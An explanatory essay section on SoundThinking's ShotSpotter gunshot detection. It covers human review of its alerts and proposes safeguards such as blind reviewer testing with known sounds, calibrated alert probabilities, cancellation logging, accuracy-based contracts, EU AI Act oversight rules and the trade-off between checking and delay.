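SoundThinking's main defence is that the roles should be separate, and it is right about that. A reviewer who has heard two seconds of audio should not decide whom to arrest, and a system that named suspects would be far more dangerous than one that reports a place and a time. We would not blame the maker of a smoke alarm if detectives charged the wrong person with arson. Separate decisions by police, prosecutors and judges also give an innocent person several chances to be cleared, and in this case one of them eventually worked.

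But a division of labour only assigns responsibility if each party can answer for its own share. Detectives should be able to explain how they concluded from a sound at a junction that Williams was holding a gun. Prosecutors should be able to explain why evidence they would not defend at a hearing was good enough for a grand jury. SoundThinking is responsible for the claim that a sound was gunfire, and it has never published a test of how often its reviewers get that wrong. It cannot fully answer for that claim by pointing out that someone else made the arrest.

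The comparison with a smoke alarm also fails once a case goes to court. The company prepares forensic reports for prosecutions, and by early 2023 it said its experts had testified in 250 cases. In such cases, it knows that prosecutors are using its evidence against a particular person, and it understands the limits of that evidence better than anyone else involved.

SoundThinking says its policy is to get involved in a case only if prosecutors, public defenders or a court ask it to, and it calls its warning about Williams "unprecedented". The policy may be reasonable, since a company that volunteered opinions could seem to be taking sides. But SoundThinking also says prosecutors were pursuing a murder charge on a theory that its evidence did not support. Under its normal policy, it would have waited for someone to ask before saying so.

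## What would make human review a real check?

Testing the reviewers would help most, because a city that doesn't know how often they are wrong can't tell whether any other change has made them more accurate. Some other safeguards, such as telling officers that a report came from a sensor, would be easy to add. But most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from other fields, or from cases in which they were missing and someone was harmed.

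### Listening before seeing the label

Reviewers apparently still see the software's label before they judge a sound. In the earlier example, a reviewer who usually followed the label caught far fewer of the software's errors than an equally skilled one who judged independently.

Hiding the label would probably help less than that example suggests, because people often make the same mistakes as the software without seeing its answer. A reviewer who never sees the label also can't benefit from it when it is right. SoundThinking could instead ask reviewers to record an answer before seeing the label, and send any disagreement to a colleague who has seen neither answer. Ten extra seconds on each of the 691,392 sounds from Chicago in 2021 would have taken about 1,900 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

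### Giving officers the odds

Officers can't tell a doubtful alert from a clear one if both are labeled "gunfire". Including a probability with each alert would fix that, but only if the number means what it seems to mean, unlike the 90% confidence alleged at Kenwood High School. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the alerts marked 70% turn out to be gunfire. The company can't check this without knowing what made the sounds.

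Officers may misread even a well-calibrated figure. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The doctors were right 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% when given numbers of patients. So "about 40 of every 100 alerts like this one are gunfire" may work better than "40%", though more than half of the doctors' answers were still wrong with numbers of patients. An officer who hears either version may also search less carefully.

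Dispatchers could use the odds to set priorities, so that officers don't have to interpret them. Durham gave all gunshot reports the same priority as household alarms, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor. Even so, the median response time to 911 reports of gunfire improved by 1.2 minutes in the pilot area, relative to the rest of the city.

### Saying where a report came from

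The officers sent to Kenwood heard that there was a suspicious person with a weapon, but not that the report came from a camera image. In its November 2026 recommendations, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says that dispatchers should tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and that such an alert alone should not justify a stop or search. The group represents the Kenwood students and offers no evidence that its proposals work, but the first addresses something that plainly went wrong.

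Labels have a mixed record. In the mammogram study, second readers did better when they knew whether a person or a machine had done the first reading. But the word "Verify" made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator, and Detroit police arrested Robert Williams despite the warning on his face match.

A specific message might work better than a general warning. For a gunshot alert, the dispatcher could say "sound sensors, checked by ear, no caller or witness", which would take a few seconds of radio time. Researchers could test this by adding a version with that wording to Paul Taylor's dispatch experiment.

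### Making cancellations reach the officer

The Lawyers' Committee also wants dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, and it wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the principal reported the alert 11 minutes after safety staff had cancelled it, so a dispatcher who checked its status would have found the cancellation.

Another of the group's proposals would prevent anyone from overriding a cancellation unless designated reviewers agreed. That could be dangerous if the reviewers had cancelled an alert for a real gun and were slow to answer the phone. A dispatcher should be able to send a car while asking the reviewers, and tell the officers about the disagreement.

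A gunshot log should keep the software's first label, the reviewer's answer and every later change, with the time, the person and the reason. Silvon Simmons's lawyer could question a witness about the "Helicopter" label because the company had kept a record of it. The company may dislike giving defence lawyers these records, but the lawyers need them to find out what was changed and challenge it.

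### Hiding known sounds in the queue

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they check. SoundThinking could test its reviewers the same way, using recordings of known origin. If 1% of the sounds from Chicago in 2021 had been tests, the company could have scored about 6,900 decisions in eleven months and told reviewers immediately which ones they got wrong.

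Testing reviewers during ordinary work matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect may be smaller for gunshot reviewers, since they approved about one sound in 16 in Chicago, but a certification test with many gunshots could still overstate how well they do on a quiet night.

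The main risk is that a test sound approved by a reviewer could reach police, so the system would have to block it automatically. A test clip could also delay a real one by several seconds. An outsider should choose the sounds, because the company would benefit from easy ones.

### Recording outcomes and paying for accuracy

Reviewers could also learn from police records, but only if officers record what they learn. The forms in Fayetteville and Chicago did not require this. A better form would have separate options for "evidence of gunfire", "another source found" and "unknown", and detectives would update it later.

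The company should not tell reviewers that an "unknown" was a mistake. If police find evidence after only half of real shootings, reviewers would learn from that feedback to dismiss real gunshots. The resolved cases are also a skewed sample, because a long burst leaves more casings than a single shot.

Contracts that penalise false alerts would correct the incentive in New York's performance score, which rises with every published alert. But too large a fine would lead reviewers to dismiss real shootings, and the right size depends on how often police discover each kind of error. Suppose a city fines the company nine times as much for a missed shooting as for a false alert. If every error were discovered, the company would minimise its fines by sending any sound with at least a 10% chance of being gunfire. If police discover half of the missed shootings but only one in ten false alerts, the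 expected fine for a missed shooting is 45 times as large as for a false alert, and the company minimises its fines by sending anything above about 2%. Basing the fines on known sounds in the queue would avoid this problem, because the city would see every error on them.

### A test with known sounds

Researchers would first need to learn what sets off the sensors. They could place cameras and observers at random spots in the coverage area for a few weeks and count the fireworks, nail guns, engines and other sources. They would then make about 3,000 such sounds in similar proportions, and fire about 500 bursts from revolvers, pistols and rifles into bullet traps. The company's sensors would record all of these sounds by day and night, in calm and windy weather.

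An outside team would keep the correct answers and add the recordings to the normal queue over two months. Each recording would have a plausible time and place, because the software uses both. At Chicago's 2021 volume, the recordings would make up about 3% of the sounds. Reviewers would know that a test was under way but not which clips were part of it. For each test clip, the screen would randomly show the software's label, no label or, occasionally, a wrong label. Comparing the results would show how much reviewers follow the software.

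If reviewers wrongly passed 20 of the 3,000 other sounds, their error rate would be 0.67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.0%. At Chicago's volume, that range would put precision between about 84% and 94%, which is narrow enough to settle most of the current dispute. If about 90% of gunfire is caught, the 500 bursts would be enough to measure that share to within about three percentage points.

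These margins treat every sound as a separate test. But if an echo at one corner fools everybody, 30 bangs there are worth far less than 30 bangs at different corners. The usual correction is:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of sounds, *k* is the number at each site, and *ρ* measures how alike the results at one site are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.05, 3,000 sounds from 100 sites give about as much information as 1,200 independent sounds, while 3,000 from 300 sites give about as much as 2,100. Testers should therefore spend their money on adding sites before adding more sounds at each site.

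The team should publish these figures, with the counts behind them:

| Figure | Broken down by |
|---|---|
| Share of gunfire caught | Weapon, number of shots and weather |
| Share of other sounds passed | Type of sound |
| Both error rates | Software alone, and reviewers shown the label, no label or a wrong label |
| Consistency | Different reviewers, and the same reviewer hearing a clip twice |
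| Calibration | Reviewer's stated probability of gunfire |
| Time taken | Right and wrong decisions |

A city could combine the two error rates with its own mix of sounds to estimate what share of its alerts are real gunfire. Judges could use the rates too, especially if proposed Rule 707 leads more judges to ask for them. The company would have to agree beforehand to let the team publish whatever it found.

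### What Chicago plans to test

Chicago may soon be able to run such a test. In October 2026, its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot in six police districts on the South and West Sides, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims", according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The city planned to begin by 3 November with one company's technology. After council members objected, Roberts halted that plan and said the pilot would cover products from several firms, but gave no firm date, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

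The pilot may also include ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in camera footage and, like Omnilert, has its own staff check the images first (Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026)).

The city has released few details, so it is unclear whether anyone will test the systems with known sounds. Without such tests, Chicago could repeat the old argument about unconfirmed alerts, with more companies involved. Installing two acoustic systems on the same streets would help a little, because if only one reported gunfire, one of them would be wrong. But both could misclassify the same firecracker as gunfire.

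Political pressure may also leave little time for testing. Nearly 72% of voters backed a replacement for ShotSpotter in a November referendum. Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, reports that on 18 November the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. A serious test would take months, but the need to finish one would be a good reason for delay.

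Other cities have used renewals to ask for changes. Springfield, Illinois, withdrew a three-year, $1.1 million renewal in September 2026 while its mayor sought changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara (2026), in *ShotSpotter stalls*). In Portland, Oregon, a community oversight group supported ShotSpotter in 2022 on conditions that included published performance data, limits on its use in prosecutions and a pilot whose results would decide renewal. These are sensible terms, but Portland dropped the plan in 2023 before trying them.

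### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. But the full text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts police where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match can do the most harm in those cases.

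The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and they will apply to the uses listed in the act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)).

Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes AI "used to dispatch" emergency services, including police. That could cover gunshot detection, though the same item also deals with emergency calls from people, and a sensor alert is not such a call. Under draft guidelines that the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes, a company could not take its system out of the high-risk category just by adding human reviewers.

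Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets reviewers overrule a machine, which ShotSpotter's reviewers can already do. It sets no standard for how often reviewers must be right.

### When checking takes time

More checking could delay help for someone who is bleeding. A November 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research estimates that ShotSpotter may have prevented 49 deaths a year in Chicago, fewer than the Crime Lab's 85. The estimated drop in deaths could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that settling the question by the usual statistical standard would take about 87 years of Chicago data, CWB Chicago reports. They argue that the city should weigh the likely benefit anyway, and estimate at least a 70% chance that it exceeded the cost.

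Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*, counts 95 shooting victims who seemed to wait a long time for help after the shutdown. Of these, 61% died, compared with about 21% of everyone shot in the city in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the effect of delay, because delay is much easier to identify when a victim is found dead hours later than when a wounded victim reaches hospital alone. Still, some of the 95 might have lived if police had found them sooner.

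Waiting 30 seconds for a second review would use up about a third of the 93-second lead that alerts had over 911 calls in Kansas City. To avoid this delay, a dispatcher could send a car at once while a second reviewer listened, then tell the officers if that reviewer disagreed. This works only if the message reaches the officers, which did not happen at Kenwood. Sending cars to false alerts also delays help for other callers, who waited longer in Chicago once police had alerts to answer.

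### Why a third listener may add little

Adding reviewers filters out few extra false alerts if they all mistake the same sounds for gunfire. Suppose each reviewer passes half of the software's false alerts, and an alert goes through only if every reviewer accepts it. If their mistakes were unrelated, three reviewers would pass only 12.5% of the false alerts. But if 40% of the false alerts sound so much like gunfire that everyone accepts them, and each reviewer independently passes one in six of the rest, two reviewers would pass about 42% and three just over 40%. Requiring all three to agree also loses real gunshots. If each recognises 95% of them and their misses are unrelated, the three together pass only about 86%.

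Adding a third reviewer would catch few more false alerts and cause more real shootings to be missed. Officers might also trust an alert more because three people had approved it. For sounds that every reviewer mistakes for gunfire, police need a different kind of evidence, such as footage from a nearby camera or a second search in daylight.
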